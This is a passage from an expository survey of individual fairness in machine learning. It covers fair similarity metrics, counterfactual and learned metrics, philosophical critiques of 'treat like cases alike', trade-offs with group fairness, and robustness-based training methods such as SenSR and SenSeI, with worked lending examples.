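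So every model is individually fair under some metric, including a model that refuses all members of one religion. Theorem 1 is no help in judging such a model, because its minimal metric merely restates the decisions in dispute. Yeom and Fredrikson therefore restrict the search to weighted ℓp metrics, which people can read. Their Theorem 2 is the rule for linear scores that gave model A's metric: the unique minimal metric in this family is the ℓ1 metric with weights |βᵢ|, the sizes of the coefficients. The reason is that

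|Σ βᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)| ≤ Σ |βᵢ| |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|,

with equality whenever all the differences push the score in the same direction.

Suppose a lender uses the score

0.3 + 0.4 × income − 0.3 × debt + 0.1 × group,

with income and debt between 0 and 1 and group either 0 or 1. The minimal metric is

0.4 × (income gap) + 0.3 × (debt gap) + 0.1 × (group gap),

where every gap is a positive number. Take an applicant in group 1 with income 0.6 and debt 0.4, and another in group 0 with income 0.5 and debt 0.6. Their scores are 0.52 and 0.32, a gap of 0.20. The metric also gives 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.20. If they swap groups and keep their finances, both score 0.42, because the bonus for group 1 exactly cancels the difference in finances. The metric still puts them 0.20 apart, since it can't depend on the direction of each difference.

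To defend this model, the lender must defend the weight of 0.1 on group. Under the minimal metric, a difference in group counts as much as an income difference of a quarter of the range. Most people would reject that for a loan, though they might accept the same weight on age in a model of medical risk.

A model that uses a proxy for group can also pass this test. Suppose the lender replaces the group term with 0.25 times the district index, on which group 1 averages 0.4 higher. The average bonus for group 1 is still 0.1, but the weight on group in the minimal metric is now zero. In their hiring example, Yeom and Fredrikson are careful to say that if applicants who differ only in race are at distance zero, the model does not *directly* use race to discriminate.

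The method is also harder to apply to neural networks than to linear models, because a network's minimal metric is not easy to compute. For their experiments, Yeom and Fredrikson instead took the metric's weights from a logistic regression on the same data. They then made the network fair under that metric using randomized smoothing, which averages the network's decisions over noisy copies of the input. These weights reflect which features predicted the outcome in past data, and those may not be the features that ought to count.

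### Similarity to a counterfactual self

Another approach to proxies is to ask what the applicant's form would have looked like if they had belonged to the other group. Kusner and colleagues introduced this idea in 2017 as counterfactual fairness. A model is counterfactually fair if it gives a person the same output as all their counterfactual twins, the versions of that person with a different value of the sensitive attribute. This corresponds to a similarity metric that sets the distance between a person and each twin to zero.

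Finding the twin requires a structural causal model. This is a set of equations that compute each feature from its causes and from a noise term, which stands for everything about the person that the equations leave out. Suppose the equation for the district index is

district = 0.4 × group + u,

and an applicant in group 1 has a district index of 0.7. First solve for the noise term, which gives u = 0.3. Then change group to 0 and keep u. The twin has a district index of 0.3. An auditor who only edited the group field would leave the index at 0.7 and so compare the applicant with a different person. The choice can reverse the verdict, as two simple scores show.

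| Score | Applicant | Only group edited | Causal twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| district | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| district − 0.4 × group | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The score that uses only the district index passes the simple edit and fails the causal comparison. The score that subtracts 0.4 for members of group 1 fails the simple edit, but it passes the causal comparison because it uses group directly. Which score is fair depends on whether the effect of group on where people live is an injustice that the lender should correct. The causal equation can describe that effect but cannot settle that question.

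Counterfactual fairness places no constraint on two applicants in the same group whose incomes differ by a few dollars. *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2024) extends it into a metric that also covers small differences. This causal fair metric is defined to be zero only between counterfactual twins and to change continuously with the noise terms of the non-sensitive features.

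Ehyaei and colleagues build the metric by replacing each non-sensitive feature with its noise term, dropping the sensitive attribute, and measuring distance on what remains. In the district example, the distance between two people is the difference between their values of the noise term u. With a radius of 0.1, the people similar to our applicant are the members of group 1 with a district index from 0.6 to 0.8 and the members of group 0 with an index from 0.2 to 0.4. They prove that, in general, the set of similar people is a union of small balls, one around each twin. A model that gives the same prediction for everyone in this set is robust to small changes and counterfactually fair at that point.

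The true equations are usually unknown, and no amount of ordinary data can determine them. Ehyaei and colleagues give an example of two causal models with three features. Both models have the same causal graph and predict the same observed data and the same results for every possible experiment. Yet for the same person, the twin's third feature is 0 under one model and at the top of its range under the other. Estimating the metric therefore requires further assumptions or a different kind of information.

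They train a neural network embedding on pairs or triplets of people whose similarity someone has already labelled. They compared three kinds of label: exact distances, near or far, and relative judgments ("closer to this person than to that one"). On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, the task was to predict whether pairs were within a given radius.

| Radius | Exact distances | Near or far | Relative judgments |
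|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.8% correct | 82.2% | 61.9% |
| 0.2 | 95.5% | 82.5% | 80.5% |

The most informative labels worked best, but they are the hardest to get from people. Ehyaei and colleagues consider near-or-far labels the practical compromise.

They then trained classifiers with the learned metric, penalising different treatment of twins and sensitivity to small changes around them. At a radius of 0.01, these classifiers were unfair or fragile at fewer points than classifiers from ordinary training or standard adversarial training. They did about as well as classifiers from a method that used the true causal equations, and their accuracy remained high.

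However, no person supplied any of the labels. For the real datasets, Ehyaei and colleagues assumed a causal model and generated the labels from it. The experiments show that a network can recover a causal metric from good labels, but not that people could provide them. To label a pair, a person would have to judge what each applicant would have been like in another group.

### Learning the metric from people

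Dwork and colleagues expected that machine learning would supply distances between members of the same group, but that comparisons across groups would require human insight. They also asked how few questions one could put to a panel of experts and still recover an approximately correct metric.

*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) proposes learning the metric from a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field and can recognise who is similar to whom but cannot write down a formula. People find it hard to give consistent numerical distances, so the arbiter mostly judges whether person a is closer to b or to c.

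Ilvento observed that the learned metric can safely underestimate distances. If the true distance between two applicants is 0.3 and the estimate is 0.2, a model that keeps their outputs within 0.2 of each other also satisfies the true condition. This limits the lender's choice of models without reducing any applicant's protection. An overestimate would allow a larger gap between outputs than the true distance permits.

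One way to get an underestimate is to choose a single reference person r and use

|d(r, x) − d(r, y)|

as the distance between x and y. If x is 0.5 from r and y is 0.3 from r, the triangle inequality guarantees that x and y are at least 0.2 apart. The procedure first sorts everybody by distance from r, using only "closer to b or c" questions. It then asks for the numerical distance of the first and last person in the list. If the two numbers differ by more than a tolerance α, it splits the list in half and repeats the step on each half. The number of numerical questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of people or with 1/α, whichever is larger, whereas 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs.

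Distances estimated from a single reference person r can be far too low. Two people who are both 0.4 from r get an estimated distance of zero, although they may be up to 0.8 apart. Ilvento therefore uses several reference people and takes the largest estimate, which still exceeds the true distance by no more than the tolerance.

The main results assume that there is one arbiter, or that all arbiters always agree, and that they never change their minds. A relaxed version allows limited errors in the numbers and lets the arbiter say that a comparison is too close to decide.

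Olson and colleagues ask no numerical questions and allow for mistakes in the comparisons. They assume a Mahalanobis metric and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of choice in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two squared distances. The expert is right about 52% of the time if the difference is 0.1, and about 95% of the time if it is 3. Their algorithm makes a rough estimate of the metric from the answers and then improves it step by step. They prove that the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of people in the data.

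Their experiments simulated answers from randomly generated "true" metrics. Classifiers trained to be fair under the estimated metric were about equally fair under the true one. But the simulation included each possible comparison with probability one half, which means hundreds of thousands of answers for a dataset of only 120 people. Each question may be easy, as Olson and colleagues argue, but no panel would answer that many.

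A deeper problem with treating every unexpected answer as a mistake is that panel members may simply disagree. If half the panel thinks postcode should count and half thinks it shouldn't, collecting more answers won't show which half is wrong. It will produce a compromise metric that may match nobody's view.

Experiments with people suggest that such disagreement is common. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) asked 20 Americans who reported having served on a jury to assess the same 200 defendants. The cases came from Florida data on COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending to help judges decide on bail. The participants rated each defendant's risk of reoffending on a five-point scale and then decided whether to grant bail. On average, they granted it to 18.9% of the defendants they had rated extremely likely to reoffend.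 One participant granted it to 76.5% of such defendants, and others to none. So even people who give two defendants the same risk rating may disagree completely about whether to grant them bail.

Wang and colleagues learned Mahalanobis metrics from the risk ratings. These metrics predicted the ratings of unseen defendants slightly better than ordinary distance did, and were clearly better at identifying which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third's. When they applied one of the methods to COMPAS's own scores, they reported an improvement "by a large margin", but the error rate fell only from 40% to 37% in one typical comparison, with a spread of about three percentage points across repetitions.

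It is also doubtful that these are fairness metrics. The participants saw each defendant's demographic details, and they earned a bonus when their bail decisions matched who actually reoffended. They were trying to predict reoffending, and nobody asked them which defendants deserved equal treatment. If a participant thought that young men from one group were especially dangerous, the learned metric would count that supposed difference as legitimate.

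*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) proposes asking experts which people are equally deserving and recording the answers as links between pairs. The method treats these links as subjective, noisy and incomplete, and needs them for only a small sample of the training data.

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) replaced the similarity metric with people's judgments about pairs of individuals. For each pair, people chose one of four answers: treat the two alike, treat A at least as well as B, treat B at least as well as A, or no constraint. The framework allows someone to want A and B treated alike, and B and C treated alike, without wanting the same for A and C, whereas a metric that puts the first two pairs at distance zero must also put the third at zero.

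The training method then looks for the most accurate classifier that is mostly consistent with the answers, weighting each constraint by the share of people who hold it. Suppose half the panel thinks that B should have at least as good a chance as A, but the model gives A an 80% chance and B a 50% chance. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the 30-point gap is 20 points too large, which counts as 10 after weighting.

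Jung and colleagues collected such judgments on COMPAS cases from 43 people. The participants differed a great deal in what they considered fair and in how much enforcing their views would reduce accuracy. A small fraction of the resulting constraints caused most of the loss in accuracy. Relaxing those few would recover most of it, but they may be the ones that the people who asked for them care about most.

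## Whether similar treatment is enough for fairness

Suppose a lender and its regulator have agreed on a fair metric. An audit finds two applicants at distance zero whose probabilities of getting a loan differ by 0.3 because one wrote a date in a different format. The model has violated the similarity condition. Whether the lender has also treated somebody unfairly depends on how well the condition captures fairness.

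Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that individual fairness cannot be a definition of fairness. One counterexample is a system that recommends refusing every applicant to a college. It treats everyone the same, so it treats similar people similarly, but applicants who would have done well there can rightly complain. In another, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending starts out individually fair, and then its makers raise every score by the same large amount. The gaps between scores stay the same, so the tool still counts as individually fair, although it now rates everyone as more dangerous for no reason.

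A defender of the definition could answer that these systems are bad but not unfair, because fairness only concerns how people fare relative to one another. This answer keeps the definition but makes it matter less, because a system can satisfy it and the college applicant still loses a place for no reason.

A more promising view is that the condition is necessary but not sufficient. Dwork and colleagues never meant it to work alone, so they paired it with a loss function. A college could satisfy the condition by refusing every applicant, but it would do badly if it wants good students. However, the loss function may reflect only the decision-maker's interests. A lender loses money when it refuses good borrowers, which gives them some protection. A court that is blamed for every released reoffender, but never for needless detention, has a reason to overstate everyone's risk. The combination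 therefore works only if the loss function also counts the errors that hurt the people being judged.

Fleisher's view is close to this position. He accepts that fairness plausibly requires similar treatment in many cases, and that a clear violation is evidence of unfairness. Meeting the requirement is also evidence of fairness, but other findings can override it.

### Deadlines and circular metrics

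In some cases, the condition doesn't even look necessary. Two people with equally strong appeals file on day 30 and day 31 of a 30-day period, and the court hears only the first. Any yes-or-no rule treats some nearly identical cases differently, but few people think this one is unfair. A minimum driving age raises the same difficulty.

A correct metric could be said to put the two appellants far apart. It could set the distance between a punctual and a late appellant at 1, and the distance between any two punctual or any two late ones at 0 if their appeals are equally strong. Such a metric is mathematically valid, but its jump between day 30 and day 31 comes from the deadline and doesn't reflect any difference in the merits of the appeals. The metric has been built to match a decision already known to be right, and Yeom and Fredrikson proved that a metric can be built to fit any model.

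The circle is fairly harmless here, because the deadline existed beforehand and has its own justification: disputes have to end at some point. Once the metric includes it, the condition still rules things out. A court that hears one late appeal and turns away another just like it violates the condition. If the metric's authors may adjust it after seeing the decisions, though, they can explain away every violation. (One could also keep a smooth metric, admit that the deadline is somewhat unfair to the late appellant, and hold that finality is worth it. Similar treatment is then one consideration among several, which is weaker than a necessary condition.)

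Race makes the circularity more serious. Fleisher describes two universities whose admissions models both use race. The first model favors white applicants because racism on campus makes them more likely to succeed there. The second adds points to Black applicants' test scores because of possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each model is individually fair under some metric. Approving of only the second requires judging that a white applicant with 1400 points and a Black applicant with 1250 may count as similar, and the similarity condition does not help with that judgment.

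Legal theorists have long objected that the maxim "treat like cases alike" is empty without a criterion of relevant likeness. Schauer's *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* (2018) credits a host of thinkers with showing this. Johnson (2018), in *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?*, called the maxim "always either unhelpful or pernicious". The published version, by Johnson and Jordan (2025), instead concludes that the maxim is not vacuous but decides far more cases than we would want.

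The fair metric shows how both worries can arise. Suppose a panel puts A and B 0.05 apart, and B and C 0.05 apart. By the triangle inequality, A and C are at most 0.10 apart, so their chances may differ by no more than 0.10, even if the panel never compared them. The condition adds no moral judgments, but it turns a few judgments into many constraints. This supports a defence Fleisher considers promising, that the metric usefully aggregates judgments people have already made. It also means that one bad judgment can distort the constraints on pairs the panel never compared.

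Data can't supply the missing judgments. Olson and colleagues call learning a fairness metric from observed data alone, without further context, mathematically ill-posed. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that using a second algorithm to choose which features count towards similarity leads to a regress, because that algorithm should also be fair, and testing it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric. Human judges avoid the regress, but they may share a bias. If every member of a panel places applicants from two groups 0.1 too far apart, averaging the judgments of a thousand members still gives a distance that is 0.1 too large.

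Fleisher also argues that for some tasks no correct metric exists. In one example, an admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Their grades and test scores are the same. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points, but the committee is still undecided. Fleisher infers that the distance between Bridget and Claire is about zero both before and after the retake. But the new Claire is clearly preferable to the old one, so those two must be further apart, and the three distances violate the triangle inequality.

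The inference from "undecided" to "similar" is weak, because two applicants can be very different without either being better. A metric could put Bridget far from both versions of Claire, and the triangle inequality would then hold. But the condition would also let the college treat Bridget and Claire as differently as it likes, so it would no longer protect Bridget against being treated worse than Claire.

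### Arbitrary decisions that have nothing to do with group

The date format example at the start of this section involves no sensitive attribute. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that such a decision is usually just a mistake. On their preferred reading, a decision is arbitrary if the method behind it serves the decision-maker's goals badly. A lender whose model reacts to date formats turns good customers away and loses money. An applicant who objects is in effect claiming that the lender has a duty to applicants to pursue its profits efficiently, and it is hard to see where such a duty would come from. Refusing someone because of race is wrong even when it is profitable, so arbitrariness in this sense can't be what makes it wrong.

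They make an exception where some other right requires a reason, most clearly in criminal justice. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that connects chance in machine learning with legal ideas such as due process, classed as arbitrary 20% of the predictions that random forests (models built from many decision trees) made on the COMPAS data. A defendant whom a court detains based on such a prediction has a much stronger complaint than a borrower who can try another bank.

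Credit is more contested. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) deals with equally good models that give the same person different predictions. It cites the view that US credit law aims to reduce arbitrariness, for example by making lenders justify their decisions. Creel and Hellman instead read such requirements as helping to expose prohibited reasons and letting applicants correct a false record or prepare a better application. On their reading, none of this presupposes a general right to a non-arbitrary decision.

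One good reason to still call some arbitrary decisions unfair is their scale. Creel and Hellman report that more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies use the same firm, HireVue, to screen candidates. Suppose ten lenders each use a model that wrongly refuses one good applicant in ten. The chance that all ten refuse a given good applicant is one in ten billion if their models are unrelated, but one in ten if they share a model. Creel and Hellman regard this systematic exclusion as the real wrong and recommend making decisions less uniform. Robustness does not prevent this exclusion, since a robust model can refuse the same good applicants just as reliably.

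The other reason is that arbitrariness may affect some groups more than others. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites several studies in which the disagreement between equally good models differed across demographic groups. A lender who knows that haphazard errors mainly affect one group, and does nothing about it, can't blame them on bad luck.

### Whether a lottery is fair

Suppose a lender gives two identical applicants the same 50% chance of a loan, and only one gets it. This satisfies Dwork and colleagues' condition, which compares chances rather than outcomes. But no difference between the applicants explains the result, so the refused applicant may reasonably say that the lender decided like cases differently.

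The best defence of the lottery is scarcity. If there is money for only one loan, somebody has to go without, and any other way of choosing would rely on a difference that doesn't matter. Marmor (2005), writing about judges, suggests that the maxim of treating like cases alike is interesting where reasons do not fully determine the decision. In such a case, two decisions can differ without either being wrong.

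The defence also depends on scarcity. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses a criterion from García-Soriano and Bonchi called maxmin fairness. A lottery is maxmin-fair if raising anyone's chance of a good outcome would require lowering the chance of someone who is no better off. With one loan and two identical applicants, each must get a 50% chance. If there is money for two loans, tossing a coin between them fails the criterion because the lender could approve both. Refusing everyone also fails whenever the lender could approve somebody, so maxmin fairness rules out Fleisher's first counterexample, which the similarity condition permits.

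Lenders who randomise do it to make the chance of approval change gradually near a cut-off, often when they have enough money for one more loan. That is a weaker reason to give an applicant who loses the draw than a shortage of money would be. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, warn that enough noise turns predictions into a lottery in which qualifications don't matter, which they consider arguably unfair in itself.

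A fragile model doesn't give identical people equal chances, even though it can look like a lottery from outside. For example, an applicant who always writes dates in the wrong format is rejected every time.

### Individual fairness and equal group rates

Fleisher recommends using the similarity condition together with group fairness. Whether a model can satisfy both depends on how far apart the groups are under the fair metric, which Dwork and colleagues measure with the earthmover distance. If we picture each group as a pile of earth of the same total weight, spread out according to where its members lie, the earthmover distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is weight times distance moved.

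Take two groups of four applicants, and let the fair metric be the difference in creditworthiness. The cheapest plan matches them rank by rank.

| Rank | Group 1 | Group 2 | Distance | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Highest | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

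The earthmover distance is the average distance moved, 0.20. Dwork and colleagues proved that if no two people are more than 1 apart, this distance equals the largest gap in approval rates between the groups that an individually fair classifier can produce. The gap can't be larger because the approval chances of each matched pair differ by at most the distance between them, so the group averages differ by at most the average distance. The proof also shows that some individually fair classifier reaches this limit. Here, a lender who approves each applicant with a chance equal to their creditworthiness reaches it, with approval rates of 40% and 60%.

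The Lipschitz condition guarantees nearly equal group rates exactly when the earthmover distance is small. If the distance is large, the rates can still be equal, for instance when everyone has a 50% chance, but the condition doesn't guarantee it.

Two groups can have the same average creditworthiness and still be far apart in earthmover distance. Suppose everyone in one group has a creditworthiness of 0.5, while half of the other group is at 0.2 and half at 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, but the earthmover distance between them is 0.3. A card company that prefers middling customers, who pay a lot of interest, could offer a card with probability 1 − |x − 0.5|, where x is creditworthiness. This policy is individually fair, but members of the first group have a 100% chance of an offer and members of the second have a 70% chance.

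Under the theorem, an individually fair lender may pass on the whole income difference between two groups if the metric counts income, even when past discrimination caused that difference. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which a minority makes up a tenth of the population. In a population of 1,000, 90 of the 100 minority members and 90 of the 900 others are in a low credit band. If people in the same band are at distance 0 and people in different bands are at distance 1, the earthmover distance between the groups is 0.8. The lender may show the better loan offer only to the high band, which contains 10% of the minority and 90% of everyone else. A hostile lender could also show the low band an advertisement designed to drive people away. It would still be individually fair, even though it would lose 90% of the minority and only 10% of the others.

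Requiring equal rates across groups as well as similar treatment can rule out every useful decision rule. Suppose the whole minority is in the low band. Similar treatment gives everyone in that band the same chance of a favorable decision. The majority's average chance can then match the minority's only if people in the high band also have that chance, so the only rule that meets both requirements is a lottery with the same odds for everyone.

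Dwork and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the similarity condition within each group and relaxing it between groups. They match each minority member to a mixture of majority members and give that person the mixture's average treatment. They choose the mixtures so that together they cover the majority evenly while the total distance stays small. Another option is to change the metric so that the strongest members of one group count as similar to the strongest members of the other. This reflects the view that the original metric fails to measure potential that people had no chance to develop.

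Eva would drop the individual metric. His criterion, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates, the share of each group that actually has the predicted trait. If the creditworthiness figures in the table are true chances of repayment, the expected base rates are 40% and 60%, and average predictions must differ by exactly 20 percentage points. The requirement that the gap be no larger is a group version of the Lipschitz condition, but Dwork and colleagues' definition has no counterpart to the requirement that it be no smaller. Eva defends this second requirement with the example of women who reoffend less often than men but get similar predictions, which seems unfair to the women.

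Base rates come from counting, so Eva argues that they avoid the problem of deciding who is similar to whom. This is only partly true, because someone still has to decide that the base rate is the right basis for comparison. In Fleisher's first university example, racism on campus lowered the success rate of Black students, and base rate tracking would let a model predict that lower rate. Eva replies that such criteria are for judging predictions, and that a college can correct for injustice afterwards when it decides whom to admit.

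The two criteria also detect different faults. Suppose a model swaps the scores of the weakest and strongest applicants in group 1. The group's average stays at 0.40, so base rate tracking does not detect the swap. The similarity condition does, because the strongest applicant now scores 0.20 while an equally creditworthy member of group 2 scores 0.70. Eva accepts this but replies that other group criteria, such as equal error rates, would reveal many such swaps. However, one swap among thousands would barely affect those criteria, and the applicants involved would still have the wrong scores.

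Xu and Strohmer consider a lender that adjusts a finished model's scores so that both groups have the same distribution, while changing the scores as little as possible (in squared error). With two groups of equal size, the best adjustment gives people of the same rank in their groups the average of their two scores, as in the last column of the table. But an applicant who scored 0.70 now gets 0.80 in group 1 and 0.55 in group 2, and no Lipschitz constant permits a gap between two people with the same original score. Xu and Strohmer prove that, unless the groups' scores already have the same distribution, even a partial adjustment along the best trade-off violates the Lipschitz condition, provided that it covers every possible score in both groups.

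ε-δ fairness is more forgiving. If no score moves by more than m, two people who started within ε of each other end up at most ε + 2m apart, so the adjusted scores are ε-δ fair whenever δ is at least ε + 2m. In the table m is 0.15, and full equality is safe if δ is at least ε + 0.30. A lender who can only accept ε + 0.10 may move everyone a third of the way, which cuts the gap between the group averages from 0.20 to about 0.13. The guarantee can be very loose in practice. When Xu and Strohmer predicted the grade averages of 20,454 law students with linear regression, their estimate of m was 0.959, so full equality came with a permitted gap of ε + 1.92.

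In this adjustment step, Xu and Strohmer measure similarity by the model's original scores. Their proof therefore shows that equal group distributions conflict with a metric that assumes those scores are accurate. If the model underrated group 1, the two applicants at 0.70 were not actually alike, and a correct metric may require moving their scores apart.

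## Training experiments that use robustness methods to obtain fairness

A lender that has chosen a fair metric still has to train a model that respects it. Enforcing the similarity condition for every pair is generally intractable, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out, so most training methods use a looser substitute. One substitute is adversarial training, which searches for the worst input near each training example. A trainer can keep this search but use the fair metric to define which inputs are near.

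Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, took an early step in this direction. They worked on classifiers that flag toxic comments, which may call "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" harmless. Their method swaps an identity term in each training comment for another one, chosen at random, and adds a penalty proportional to

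|g(x) − g(x′)|,

where g is the classifier's score on a log-odds scale, x is the comment and x′ is the swapped version. Garg and colleagues reported that this made the classifier treat such pairs more alike without harming its performance. The method needs a list of terms to swap, and some swaps change what a comment means. Garg and colleagues therefore let the trainer leave out pairs that should not get equal scores.

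### How SenSR works

In *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) replaced the list of swaps with a metric and the random choice with a search for the worst case. They took the idea from studies in which investigators send employers matched résumés that differ only in the name. In the best-known study, résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. Their method, SenSR, automatically searches for such edits and trains the model on them.

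The trainer first chooses the sensitive directions, which are the changes in a record that the metric will ignore. An expert can specify them, or the trainer can learn them from data.

SenSR next searches for the changes to the data that raise the model's average loss most. Ordinary adversarial training lets each example move within its own ball, whereas SenSR sets a single limit, ε, on changes to the whole dataset. The datasets within this limit form a Wasserstein ball. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earthmover distance, here measures each change by the squared fair distance between the original and altered records. Changing a label counts as an infinite distance, so the search can alter an applicant's record but not whether the applicant repaid.

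With 100 applicants and ε = 0.01, the search can move every applicant by 0.1, or move one by 1 and leave the other 99 unchanged. The average squared distance is 0.01 either way. Moves along the sensitive directions count as zero distance, so the search can always switch an applicant's group if that raises the loss.

Searching over all possible datasets sounds hopeless, but there is an equivalent problem, called the dual, that deals with one person at a time. The worst average loss equals

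min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + average over i of max over x [ loss(x, yᵢ) − λ d(x, xᵢ)² ] }.

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the record and label of person i, and λ sets the penalty on distance. Suppose that moving anyone's income by t in the harmful direction raises the loss by 0.4t. With λ = 2, the best move maximises 0.4t − 2t², which gives t = 0.1. The average squared distance is then 0.01, exactly the budget. With λ = 1, the best move is 0.2, and the average squared distance is 0.04, four times the budget. The correct λ is therefore 2, and the formula gives a worst average loss that is 0.02 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.04 above the original. Moving everyone by 0.1 directly raises the average loss by the same amount.

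At each training step, the algorithm draws a batch of examples and searches for the altered version of each that has the highest loss after subtracting a penalty for distance from the original. It increases the penalty's weight if the batch's changes exceeded the distance limit and decreases it if they fell below the limit. Then it updates the model on the altered examples with their original labels. Apart from the penalty, this is the procedure of Mądry and colleagues with a different distance metric.

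SenSR differs from Dwork and colleagues' definition in two ways. It compares the output for an altered record with the correct label rather than with the output for the original record, so it requires both accuracy and fairness. It also controls an average over the dataset. Yurochkin and colleagues state that their search can detect only aggregate violations, so a model can pass while treating a few people very differently from others like them.

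### What a wrong metric costs

A trainer has only n examples and an estimated metric, but wants a model that is fair to the whole population under the true metric. Yurochkin and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the worst-case losses in these two situations. The bound has four terms. Three shrink towards zero as n grows, and the other is

L × δ_c × D² / √ε.

L measures how steeply the loss can change with fair distance, D is the largest distance between two people, and δ_c is the largest error in the squared distance, as a fraction of D². More data on applicants reduces this term only if it also improves the metric, so recording more loans does not help if the metric comes from a panel with a shared bias. Cutting the budget to a quarter doubles the term. Yurochkin and colleagues call the bound crude, so it is better evidence of what the error depends on than of its size.

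Their 2019 experiment on names tests the metric's role directly. They trained a small network on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, to classify words as positive ("smart") or negative ("anxiety"). They then gave it 94 first names, 49 typical of white Americans and 45 typical of Black Americans. A name should carry no sentiment, so the fair metric sets the distance between any two names to zero.

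SenSR learned the sensitive directions from a list of about 11,000 popular New York City baby names, with no information on race or gender. Only 32 of these were among the test names. SenSR used the 50 directions along which the listed names varied most. The cuisine gap in the table compares "Let's go get Italian food" with "Let's go get Mexican food" to check whether the effect extends beyond names.

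| Training | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Robust, Euclidean distance | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Ordinary, sensitive directions removed from the input | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR, directions from baby names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, directions from the test names | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

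The gaps are differences in average log-odds. A race gap of 7.01 means that the odds of a positive verdict were about 1,100 times as high for a typical white name as for a typical Black name. Robust training under Euclidean (straight-line) distance reduced this ratio to about 48, and SenSR reduced it to 1.35. Both methods search for worst cases around the training data, so their results differ mainly because they use different metrics.

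The table also shows how much the search contributes. Deleting the sensitive directions from the input, without any search, reduced the race gap to 1.00, which is most of the improvement. For gender, Euclidean robust training did better than deletion, but only SenSR, which searches along the sensitive directions, brought the gap close to zero.

In the last row, the researchers used the 94 test names themselves as sensitive directions. The race gap fell to 0.11, but the cuisine gap was 1.11, almost five times as large as with the baby names. They describe this as overfitting and warn that expert knowledge can be too specific to generalise. A single pair of sentences is weak evidence, but the problem is familiar from software testing, where a program tuned to pass known tests may fail on new ones.

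### Husbands and wives in the Adult data

The second SenSR experiment used the Adult census data on about 45,000 people to predict whether each earned at least $50,000. The sensitive directions were the gender field, the race field, and a learned direction that best predicts gender from the other fields. The learned direction was included to capture proxies for gender, but the experiment had no equivalent direction for race.

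Only a quarter of the people in the data earn $50,000, so the researchers reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on the rest. They also copied each record, changing only whether the person was a husband or a wife, or only gender and race, and counted how often all the copies of a record got the same prediction.

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Same answer for husband and wife | Same answer across gender and race |
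|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% |
| Sensitive directions removed | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% |

Removing the sensitive directions guarantees the same prediction across gender and race, because those fields are no longer part of the model's input, and it barely reduces accuracy. But it hardly makes predictions more consistent between husbands and wives, since that information is in a different field. SenSR improved that consistency much more, although nobody had listed "husband" or "wife" as sensitive. It reduced balanced accuracy by four points.

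Adversarial debiasing is a group fairness method, distinct from adversarial training, that trains a second network to predict the sensitive attribute from the model's output. It more than halved the gap between men and women in how often the model correctly identified high earners. But the model was less consistent than one trained ordinarily, so group fairness improved while individual fairness got worse.

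### Penalising differences between outputs

Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SENSEI*, kept the metric and the search but changed what the search looks for. SenSeI minimises

ordinary loss + ρ × R,

where R is the largest average difference between people's outputs and those of their comparable counterparts, again within a budget for distance. The true label appears only in the first part. The trainer can therefore set the weight on fairness, ρ, separately, as Benussi and colleagues later did with their weight λ.

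The change matters for an applicant who defaulted, if the model gives her a 60% chance of approval but would give her counterpart in the other group 30%. SenSR searches for a record with a higher loss. Because she defaulted, the counterpart's lower score has a lower loss, so SenSR trains on her original record. SenSeI searches for a record with a different output, so it selects the counterpart and penalises the gap of 30 percentage points.

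SenSeI still controls an average. Yurochkin and Sun prove that if R is at most δ, then at most a fraction δ/τ of people have a similar counterpart whose output differs from theirs by τ or more. With δ = 0.02, up to a fifth of applicants could have a similar counterpart whose chance of approval differs from theirs by 10 percentage points or more.

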